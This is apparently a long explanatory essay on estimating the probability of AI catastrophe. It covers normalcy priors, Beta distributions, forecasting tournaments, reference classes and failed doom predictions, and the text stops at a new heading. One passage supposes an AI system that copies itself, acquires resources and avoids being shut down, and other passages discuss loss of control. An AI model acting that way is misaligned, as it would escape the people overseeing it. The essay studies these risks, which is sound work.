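Forecasts of modest change have been the most accurate about AI's wider effects. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and he says most forecasters also expected no large effects on output or employment by now. These forecasts were correct. The AI Digest's respondents forecast a fivefold rise in public concern, which was too high.

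AI assisted with only a small share of most work, which helps to explain its weak effect on output. At the end of 2025, it assisted with 5.7% of tasks. If it halved the time people spent on those tasks, and they were of average length, it saved people less than 3% of their working hours.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. His view fits the small effects on output well but the growth in revenue badly. It is also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

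Most of the dramatic forecasters also predicted small effects by now, so the small effects so far are little evidence against them. Todd expected rapid progress alongside an ordinary economy, and *AI 2027* places its upheavals later. When both sides expect the same outcome, observing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The next few years should distinguish them better. For example, Carlini's readers disagreed about unemployment in 2030. The typical answer was close to no change, but many readers expected a large enough increase that their 90% ranges lay entirely above 4%.

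## Setting a normalcy prior and discounting an argument with it

Both sides of the argument about AI mostly expected an ordinary economy in 2026, so seeing one has not narrowed their disagreement. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe still depend on the probability they started from and how much they let arguments change it. Both calculations are simple, but the results vary enormously with choices that people seldom state.

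### A prior from a record with no catastrophes

If someone lists past inventions that might have destroyed civilisation and finds that none did, the observed rate of catastrophe is zero. Zero is a bad estimate for the next invention, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence could change the estimate.

The usual solution is to start with a probability distribution over the unknown rate and update it after each case. Statisticians often choose a *Beta distribution*, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *n* harmless cases and no catastrophes, the probability that the next case is a catastrophe is

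$$P = \frac{a}{a + b + n}$$

The parameters act like imaginary earlier cases, *a* of them catastrophic and *b* harmless. Beta(0.5, 0.5) adds half a case of each kind and gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Laplace's rule adds one of each and gives 1/(*n* + 2). It treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any real cases are counted.

| What someone counts | Harmless cases | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule |
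|---|---|---|---|
| Only inventions that seemed to threaten civilisation | 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% |
| A long list of major inventions | 80 | 0.62% | 1.2% |

Switching to Laplace's rule never quite doubles the estimate, while switching to the longer list cuts it by about 90%. Anyone who wants a low prior can get one by adding more harmless inventions to the list. But eighty harmless inventions are good evidence about AI only if most of them could have caused a catastrophe, and inventions such as bicycles could not have.

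Counting years instead of inventions makes the problem worse. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *m* years, after *n* years without one, is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the count starts 300,000 years ago, the chance of a catastrophe between now and 2100 is about 0.025%. If it starts with the first nuclear weapons in 1945, the chance is 47%, or about 28% with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The 47% isn't a serious forecast, but it shows that 81 years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low.

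The formula also assumes that someone would have recorded a catastrophe if one had happened. That is reasonable for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but not for human extinction.

### How far an argument moves the prior

A prior of 1% is odds of 1:99. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or 9.2%. With a ratio of 2, the probability is 2/101, or about 2%. The table shows the same calculation for the two Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors.

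| Prior | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 6.25% | 11.8% | 40% |

Someone who starts with a prior of 6.25% and finds the argument weak ends up more worried than someone who starts at 1% and finds it strong. Two people can therefore agree about the argument but disagree about the risk, or agree about the risk but disagree about the argument.

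The more often harmless inventions attract persuasive warnings of catastrophe, the lower the likelihood ratio of such a warning. If 10 of 100 harmless past inventions had attracted one, and a catastrophic invention would attract one 90% of the time, the ratio would be 90%/10%, or 9. If 50 of the harmless inventions had attracted one, the ratio would be 90%/50%, or 1.8.

There are two sound ways to use the record with 50 false alarms:

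- Start from all 100 inventions, which gives a prior of 0.5/101, or 0.5%. Then multiply the odds by 1.8 because AI has attracted a persuasive warning. The result is 0.9%.
- Start from only the 50 inventions that attracted warnings, which gives 0.5/51, or 1%. Make no further adjustment for the warning, because every case in this group had one.

The results nearly agree because each method uses the same facts once. The mistake is to take the 1% from the second method and then use the same 50 false alarms to discount new evidence. Suppose an experiment's result is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. That result should raise the probability of danger from 1% to 9.2%. A sceptic who cuts the ratio from 10 to 2 because of the 50 false alarms will get only 2%. But the 1% was low only because of those false alarms, so the sceptic has counted them twice. Cutting the ratio needs a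 separate reason, such as selective reporting.

Discounts can add up quickly. In 2025 a blogger worked through eleven reasons why AI might not end in doom and calculated a 37.5% chance that it would. This seemed far too high to the blogger, who discounted it for failed doomsday prophecies, the low estimates of superforecasters, and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. Together these discounts reduced the estimate to 3.38%, dividing the odds by about 17. But they overlap, because superforecasters also know about failed prophecies and have presumably allowed for them.

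A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), the blogger called the old method "completely wrong" and withdrew two of the discounts. One reason was that many of the people warning about AI are leading researchers in the field, whereas most prophets of doom had no expertise in what they warned about. The other was that the insiders were no longer calm.

The blogger kept only the discount for superforecasters, as a weighted average. The detailed argument now gave 42.22%, the median superforecaster gave 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, and the superforecasters got 60% of the weight:

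$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% = 17.42\%$$

The blogger admits that the weight is largely arbitrary, and so is the choice of average. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5%. The superforecasters' figure was also for the death of a tenth of humanity, a milder outcome than extinction.

### Karnofsky on "that's too wild"

Many people apply a normalcy prior without giving it a number. According to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, most machine learning researchers implicitly assume that AI will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise, rather than confidently believing that it will. An implicit assumption is hard to test or argue with.

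Karnofsky was defending forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, good or bad. He had the same reaction to them at first and tried to turn it into checkable arguments. He suspects that "that's too wild" usually means there is a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely, however good the detailed case for it.

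One simple way to set the prior is to count centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky had put the chance for this century at 15–30%.

Karnofsky answered that this century isn't a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. He also thought it reasonable to expect civilisation to start spreading across the galaxy in the next 1,000 centuries, which would give each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. From that prior, the evidence about AI would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 180 to reach 15%, or about 430 to reach 30%. He accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof.

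Another simple objection is that people have tried to build such AI for decades and failed. The mathematics is the same as in the *sunrise problem* of estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Researchers at Open Philanthropy adapted it to AI, counting from 1956 and considering how fast the number of researchers and the amount of computation were growing. The table compares their estimates with Karnofsky's and with those from Laplace's rule, applied to one attempt a year up to 2021. The last column shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from Open Philanthropy's best guess to Karnofsky's estimate.

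| AI arrives by | Laplace's rule | Open Philanthropy (best guess and range) | Karnofsky | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 19% | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 37% | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 54% | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 |

On this approach, the burden of proof is light. A few decades of failure are weak evidence about whether a problem will take fifty years or five hundred, and the amount of effort was still growing quickly. But the estimates are only for when AI arrives, so a sceptic could accept all of them and still think a disaster afterwards is very unlikely.

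Karnofsky found the objection from economic growth harder to answer. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for over 200 years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. He replied that growth has mostly been accelerating over the whole of economic history, and that extending this acceleration leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He still thought two centuries of steady growth were a good reason to doubt dates as early as 2036. As with solar power, the two sides disagree about which trend to extend.

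Karnofsky also considered the objection that AI has a long history of hype. He relied on Muehlhauser's finding that forecasts of imminent human-level AI came mostly in one period, 1956 to 1973, rather than in repeated waves.

Karnofsky is weakest when he answers the objection that people are always claiming enormous stakes for their own cause, and most of them must be wrong. He said the question was whether his cause had better arguments or more trustworthy supporters, and that anyone who had read that far into his series was well placed to judge. But people who read that far are more likely than other people to be sympathetic already.

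### Sempere's two discounts

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, makes a similar objection in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk is less than one in a million won't devote a career to arguing that.

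One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so the arguments will seem to favor it even to a fair-minded reader. Winning most of the debates is therefore weak evidence of being right. The conclusion can still be true, though, and the same forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution had compiled similar collections of rebuttals to creationists.

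Like Landau-Taylor's point about the demand for stories of doom, this is a reason to lower the likelihood ratio, and to lower it more for arguments than for experiments. Doing so does not count the record of failed predictions twice, because the reason concerns who produces the arguments today. But AI companies have a lot of money and a strong interest in finding good arguments that their products are safe, so the imbalance in effort is less obvious than it would be for an obscure academic theory.

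Sempere also discounts long chains of reasoning that depend on imprecise concepts. He gives the example of a land value tax, which economists argue cannot distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. The logic looks sound, but someone has to measure the value of land separately from whatever is built on it, and they can get that wrong. Sempere thinks that many arguments about AI have similar gaps. People developed them before deep learning took off, with very different systems in mind, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but not that one can infer much from this about the next few decades.

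A long chain of steps lowers the probability of its conclusion because every step has to hold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Nate Soares, who worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this method is biased towards low answers. Small errors do add up, since raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each and the last to 100% gives about 13%. Others argue that doom could come about in many ways, so it is survival that requires many things to go right. Sempere felt social pressure to accept Soares's objection outright but preferred to give both views some weight.

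One of the methods Sempere suggests is to ask how likely the model is to be roughly right, and what the risk would be if it isn't:

$$P = P(\text{model right}) \times p_{\text{model}} + P(\text{model wrong}) \times p_{\text{otherwise}}$$

If a model puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%, has an even chance of being right, and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the combined estimate is 22.5%. Doubting the model this much roughly halves the estimate, which would still be 20% if the risk were otherwise zero. Getting down to 1% would require being almost certain that the model is wrong. A faulty model can also be wrong in either direction, as Cotra's was about algorithms.

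Sempere's discounts are moderate. He puts the chance of doom at around 10% and is arguing against people who put it at 80%. He also warns that he may be rationalising a gut feeling, and that he is partly arguing against views from 2016–2019 that perhaps nobody still holds.

### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

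Some of the gap comes from disagreement about whether very advanced AI will arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

Selection probably explains some of it too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

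People are also bad at putting numbers on very unlikely events. When researchers asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave different examples, it was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected experts and superforecasters less, because they had more practice or firmer views, but nobody had tested this.

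Past accuracy is little help in deciding which group to trust about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the tournament's settled questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of that risk. The superforecasters also earned their good reputation on questions about the next year or two, and *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* points out that forecasts on Metaculus are less accurate for more distant events.

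Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is no prospect of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts somewhat against the high estimates, although the superforecasters changed their minds just as little.

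Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year on the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

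### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

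The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Some of this change was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

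The two groups' final odds differed by a factor of about 200. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap was not simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The participants disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

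These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. So the groups disagreed about both the prior and the likelihood ratio, and these differences multiply. A 20-fold difference in prior odds and a 10-fold difference in the likelihood ratio would be enough to produce the whole gap.

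The sceptics said what evidence would raise their estimate of catastrophe. One of the best questions the groups found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute's research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%. If it happened, their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, mainly because the sceptics thought a positive result so unlikely.

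The gap narrows over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. This question includes outcomes short of extinction, so these answers don't show that the sceptics expect the same catastrophe at a later date. But they do suggest that the sceptics are optimistic about this century largely because they expect trouble to take longer to arrive.

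### Why uncertainty doesn't mean safety

The economist Tyler Cowen doesn't think anyone should argue over these probabilities at all. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He argued that stories of destruction are easy to tell, while explaining in advance how a complicated society will hold together is hard, so people who think about the subject for long tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

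Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". He asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and argued that nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

Alexander tried three ways to make Cowen's argument work. One was that Cowen might have meant that inventions almost never kill everyone, so the base rate is very low. Alexander replied that, by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out each time. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a hundred harmless inventions give a risk of 0.5%, while twelve extinctions out of twelve give 96%. Radical uncertainty provides no basis for choosing between the two records.

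Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Someone could suggest that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but listing 99 harmless possibilities and one deadly one does not make the risk 1%. It is also wrong to treat the risk as zero until someone proves otherwise, which was the third interpretation. Alexander compared that approach with the early days of COVID-19, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but nobody had yet studied the question.

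Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is to say 50%, but this has the same weakness as the list of futures, because the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. Extinction gets 50% if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but 25% if they are extinction, decline, stagnation and prosperity. His actual estimate was 33%, which he said came from thinking about AI in particular.

Cowen's argument works better against people who are very confident of doom. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* noted that real uncertainty about how safe AI is should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt a 95% estimate of doom as well as a 0.01% one. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* complains that people who reject rates taken from historical trends "only appeal to uncertainty" and offer nothing in their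 place. The complaint is fair, because uncertainty alone can't support a high estimate either.

### When a low probability is worth acting on

A low estimate of the risk can still justify acting on it. Some of the sceptics in the 22-person project found their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce major risks. Cowen himself supports work on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

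Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk it removes and what it costs, as well as on the probability. Suppose that a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Taking the sceptics' 0.12% as that risk, and a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected number of lives saved is

$$0.0012 \times 0.1 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} \approx 1 \text{ million}$$

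That would easily justify a few years of research or testing, but it might not justify a measure that also delayed useful medicines. About 60 million people die each year, so if the measure held back treatments that would have prevented 2% of those deaths for one year, about 1.2 million people would die as a result, slightly more than the measure would save. With the concerned group's 20%, the same measure would save about 164 million lives in expectation, far more than the delay would lose. Counting the future generations who would never be born would strengthen the case at either probability.

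The two groups could therefore agree on precautions with small downsides while disagreeing about those with large ones, such as a long pause in AI development. Expected values also become unreliable when the probability is tiny and more or less invented. A person could justify almost anything by multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by a large enough disaster. The sceptics' 0.12% is not that small, but the public's answers differed between percentages and odds, which shows how easily such numbers can change.

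Sempere thinks the difference between his 10% estimate and much higher ones matters little for most practical purposes, but it does affect which precautions he prefers. Because he is less sure that AI will cause the next great disaster, he favours measures such as bunkers, which could also protect people from other dangers.

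## Checking whether the reference class fits AI

The eleven sceptics and the eleven worriers disagreed partly because they started from different past cases. Freitas-Groff compared several classes of past cases in his 2023 report. The table shows the chance he estimated from each class that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Average | Lowest to highest |
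|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | 0% to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | almost 0% to 59% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0% to 67% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and his overall range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Much of the argument about the prior is therefore about which row AI belongs in.

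### How Freitas-Groff built the classes

For known extinction risks, he collected published estimates based on some data, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and left out personal guesses. They averaged about one in a million a year, or 0.005% over fifty years. He expects this to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and a system that pursues goals could be more dangerous than an asteroid. But scientists have studied the known risks closely, and someone might give AI a lower figure because the evidence for its danger is thinner.

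He took inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe, which is a subjective test. None of them caused human extinction, so he used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Counting every invention separately gave 0.6%, and grouping them into categories gave 5%. He also estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, assumed the same share for the past, and got 6.3%.

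The species class starts with humans, who reached new places shortly before about half of the world's species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) died out. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species extinct. Averaged over all eight, the extinction rate is 6.25%. Averaged over the 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11%. He included all of these figures, as well as some for mammals that people introduced to new places. The averaging is hard to justify if the worry is about AI that is smarter than everyone else, because species such as gorillas were never smarter than all the others.

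He also had to decide how fast AI would act, since humans took thousands of years. He gave half the weight to AI working no faster than humans did, which makes extinction within fifty years practically impossible. He gave the other half to AI working at a speed proportional to its computing power, for which he relied on Cotra's biological anchors. In that case, fifty years is more than enough time.

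To combine the classes, he gave the most weight to species, less to known extinction risks and much less to the rest. An ordinary weighted average gives 3.75%. A geometric average, which averages the logarithms of the odds, gives 0.03%. The results differ so much because very small numbers pull a geometric average down. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the ordinary average is 5% and the geometric one is about 0.1%. The choice of average changes his answer by a factor of more than 100, as much as many of the choices between classes do.

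The work is rough, as Freitas-Groff says. His summary gives an average of 6.7% for species, while his detailed section gives 8.2%. But his general conclusion doesn't depend on such details. He thinks history is consistent with probabilities in the single digits or low double digits, and that the reference classes give some reason to doubt anything much higher. Only two kinds of figure reach 50% or more: the megafauna rate for humans alone, and the share of car models that makers recall within fifty years, which is a very loose stand-in for extinction.

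All these estimates are for extinction, which is only part of what AI catastrophe means. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, using classes such as governments, corporations and past inventions that transformed society. The results ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%. AI could run much of the economy while following people's instructions, so these aren't estimates of catastrophe either. But extinction rates alone don't cover AI gaining control of resources, an outcome with more historical precedents.

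### The dispute over the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo made the classic argument for starting a forecast from past cases, which they called the outside view. People who plan a project imagine the steps that lead to success and overlook most of the ways it could go wrong, while a record of similar projects includes the delays that nobody foresaw. If forecasters apply both methods with equal skill, they wrote in 1993, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Their examples were projects and business decisions, for which a planner can usually find plenty of similar cases.

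Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about AI, objected in a 2010 LessWrong post that people use the outside view to end discussions. He said they name a reference class, announce its base rate and dismiss every detail of the actual case as the sort of thing biased people always say. He accepted the method for repeated, similar tasks, such as students guessing when they will finish an assignment, but not for a new kind of event that merely resembles some old ones.

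Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". By then they were applying it to reference classes, trend lines, expert opinion, corrections for bias and the feeling that a claim is too weird. He pointed out that evidence for one of these methods is not evidence for the others. The forecasting record supports him, since trend forecasts have done well but nobody has shown that a feeling of weirdness predicts anything.

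Another complaint is that each side picks the reference class that suits it, a practice known as "reference class tennis". For example, *The Boring Truth About AI* (Bhide, 2024) argues that transformative technologies develop gradually, and that AI is more like telephones and vaccines than nuclear weapons. Yet the bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. If the class contains only technologies that developed slowly, it can't show that AI will develop slowly too.

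Freitas-Groff replies to both objections. He recommends starting the discussion with a base rate and then adjusting the odds for the arguments, which answers Yudkowsky. On reference class tennis, he says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low number. This is a good defence of the exercise. Someone who says 0.01% is treating AI roughly like an asteroid, and someone who says 60% is treating it like the arrival of humans in Australia. They can then argue about the comparison, which is easier than arguing about the number. Even so, sensible people could still choose estimates a hundred times apart.

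### How a reference class can fail

**Nobody survives to record the event.** Imagine 1,000 planets that each face a danger with a 50% chance of killing everyone. People on the 500 surviving planets would look back on a perfect safety record, and so would survivors on planets where the danger was only 1%. Humanity's record of avoiding extinction has the same problem. For asteroids, people can count the craters left by impacts too small to kill everyone. The species class also avoids the problem, because humans are here to find the fossils of extinct animals. Freitas-Groff thinks the effect matters less for recent dangers such as nuclear war than for natural ones that people have faced throughout their history.

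**The warning led people to prevent the disaster.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without those limits, and about two thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. A grader who checked only whether the ozone layer had collapsed would count this warning as a false alarm.

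The year 2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The fault did cause some harm. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their babies' risk of Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had no serious trouble. Some of the repairs were needed, but the most alarming predictions would probably have been wrong even without them.

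Anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can say that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs checking. It is convincing for ozone because scientists saw the damage begin and governments then removed its cause. Another good test is to compare places that acted with places that didn't, as with the Y2K bug.

**The cause is different.** Many people who fear a loss of control are worried about AI systems that pursue goals. Asteroids, telephones and vaccines don't, so a class of such things leaves out the cause these people have in mind. The species class matches better here. Humans killed other animals through hunting and disease, and Freitas-Groff admits that these may have little to do with AI, but he sees them as examples of a more general pattern in which one species expands into an environment without regard for its neighbours. The comparison also has a weakness, because people design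 and test AI systems, whereas mammoths had no say in how humans turned out.

**A trend breaks.** In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, which would keep most people poor. This fairly described the previous few thousand years, but it was about to stop being true. The world's population has since grown from about one billion to more than eight billion, and most people eat better than their ancestors did. More historical data would only have made Malthus more confident. To predict better, he would have needed to notice that industry and science were changing the conditions behind the trend.

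**There are too few cases.** Freitas-Groff tried to estimate AI risk by extrapolating from a database of accidents involving AI systems since 1982. At most a few dozen had killed anyone. He fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls and extended them to 8 billion deaths, but none of the curves fitted the data properly. One result implied that AI was more likely to kill everyone in a single year than in the whole history of AI companies. He rightly calls this a fluke and considers the reference class uninformative about extinction.

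A clean record can also be too short to prove much. If each of *n* past cases had a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Freitas-Groff asked how high *p* could be before this chance fell to 1%. The answer is 40% for nine categories of threatening invention and 5.5% for about 80 separate inventions. So the nine categories are consistent with a low risk but can't exclude a very high one.

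### What the failed predictions of doom do support

Paul Ehrlich's prediction is probably the most useful of the failed ones, because it is clear why he was wrong. In *The Population Bomb* he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that no emergency programme could prevent it. Famines that decade killed people in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere, but far fewer than he predicted. Farmers in Asia were already planting new, higher-yielding wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

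Ehrlich can't claim, as Molina and Rowland could, that people listened and prevented the disaster, because he had said it was too late. His prediction failed because he assumed that people would not adapt in time, when they had strong reasons to do so. Food shortages build up over months or years, everyone can see them, and high prices reward anyone who grows more. The same goes for many predictions that the world will run out of some metal or fuel. These predictions are a good reference class for disasters that arrive gradually, give clear warning and are profitable to solve.

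Some worries about AI belong in that class. If data centres run short of electricity, prices will rise and companies will build more power stations. The everyday faults of AI systems partly belong there too, because customers complain and developers don't want to lose them. A sudden loss of control doesn't fit so well, because people may get only one chance to respond. A slow loss of control also fits less well if it looks like success until it is too late to reverse. Whether people would get clear warnings while they could still act depends on facts about AI that can't be learned from Ehrlich's famine predictions.

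The famine predictions do give a more general reason to place less trust in claims that nothing anybody does will help. Such claims require the forecaster to predict how millions of people will respond as well as how the danger will develop.

Warnings about AI are starting to build a track record of their own. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. The latest round, in September 2026, followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha finds the warnings familiar, and hearing one for the fourth time adds little evidence. But repetition doesn't show that a warning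 was wrong, and the end of the decade is still years away.

### A century of growth, or ten thousand years

Economic growth has a longer and better record than most reference classes, but it still supports opposite predictions about AI, depending on the period chosen. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century. Cars, television and computers all arrived during that time without changing the rate much, so someone who starts from this record will expect AI not to change it much either. Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up. The world economy took something like a thousand years to double in the age of farming, and now takes about 25.

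A simple model covers both possibilities. Let *Y* be the size of the economy, and suppose that

$$\text{growth rate} = a \times Y^{\,b}$$

If *b* is zero, the growth rate never changes. If *b* is greater than zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With *b* at 0.5, for example, every doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If the next one took 24 years, the following ones would take 17, 12 and 8.5 years, and so on. If *T* is the length of the next doubling, all the later ones together fit into a limited time:

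$$\frac{T}{1-2^{-b}} = \frac{24}{1-2^{-0.5}} \approx 82 \text{ years}$$

The model therefore predicts an infinite economy in 82 years, which is impossible, so a trend like this has to break at some point. The model can still be useful, because growth could become very fast before the trend broke. David Roodman fitted a more sophisticated model of this kind to twelve thousand years of estimates for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and Karnofsky used such projections when he argued that explosive growth this century was plausible.

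The acceleration seems to have stopped once. The world economy grew faster in the 1960s than it has in most years since. One explanation is that growth used to speed itself up by increasing the population. More food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. In the twentieth century, people started having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. AI could restore it if companies can spend their income on machines that do research, since companies wouldn't buy fewer machines as they got richer.

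The data for the early millennia are also poor. Historians mostly estimate the size of the world economy in 5000 BC by multiplying a guess at the population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growth jumped twice, first with farming and then with industry, instead of accelerating smoothly. If he is right, two jumps are too few to predict when another might come.

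Both trends are real, so we can't use the length of the record to choose between them. The last century is the better guide if AI remains a tool that makes human researchers somewhat faster, but the longer record becomes more relevant if AI can replace them. Either way, growth is evidence about how much AI will change the world rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe, since an economy that doubles every year could be wonderful for the people living in it.

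### AI as a normal technology

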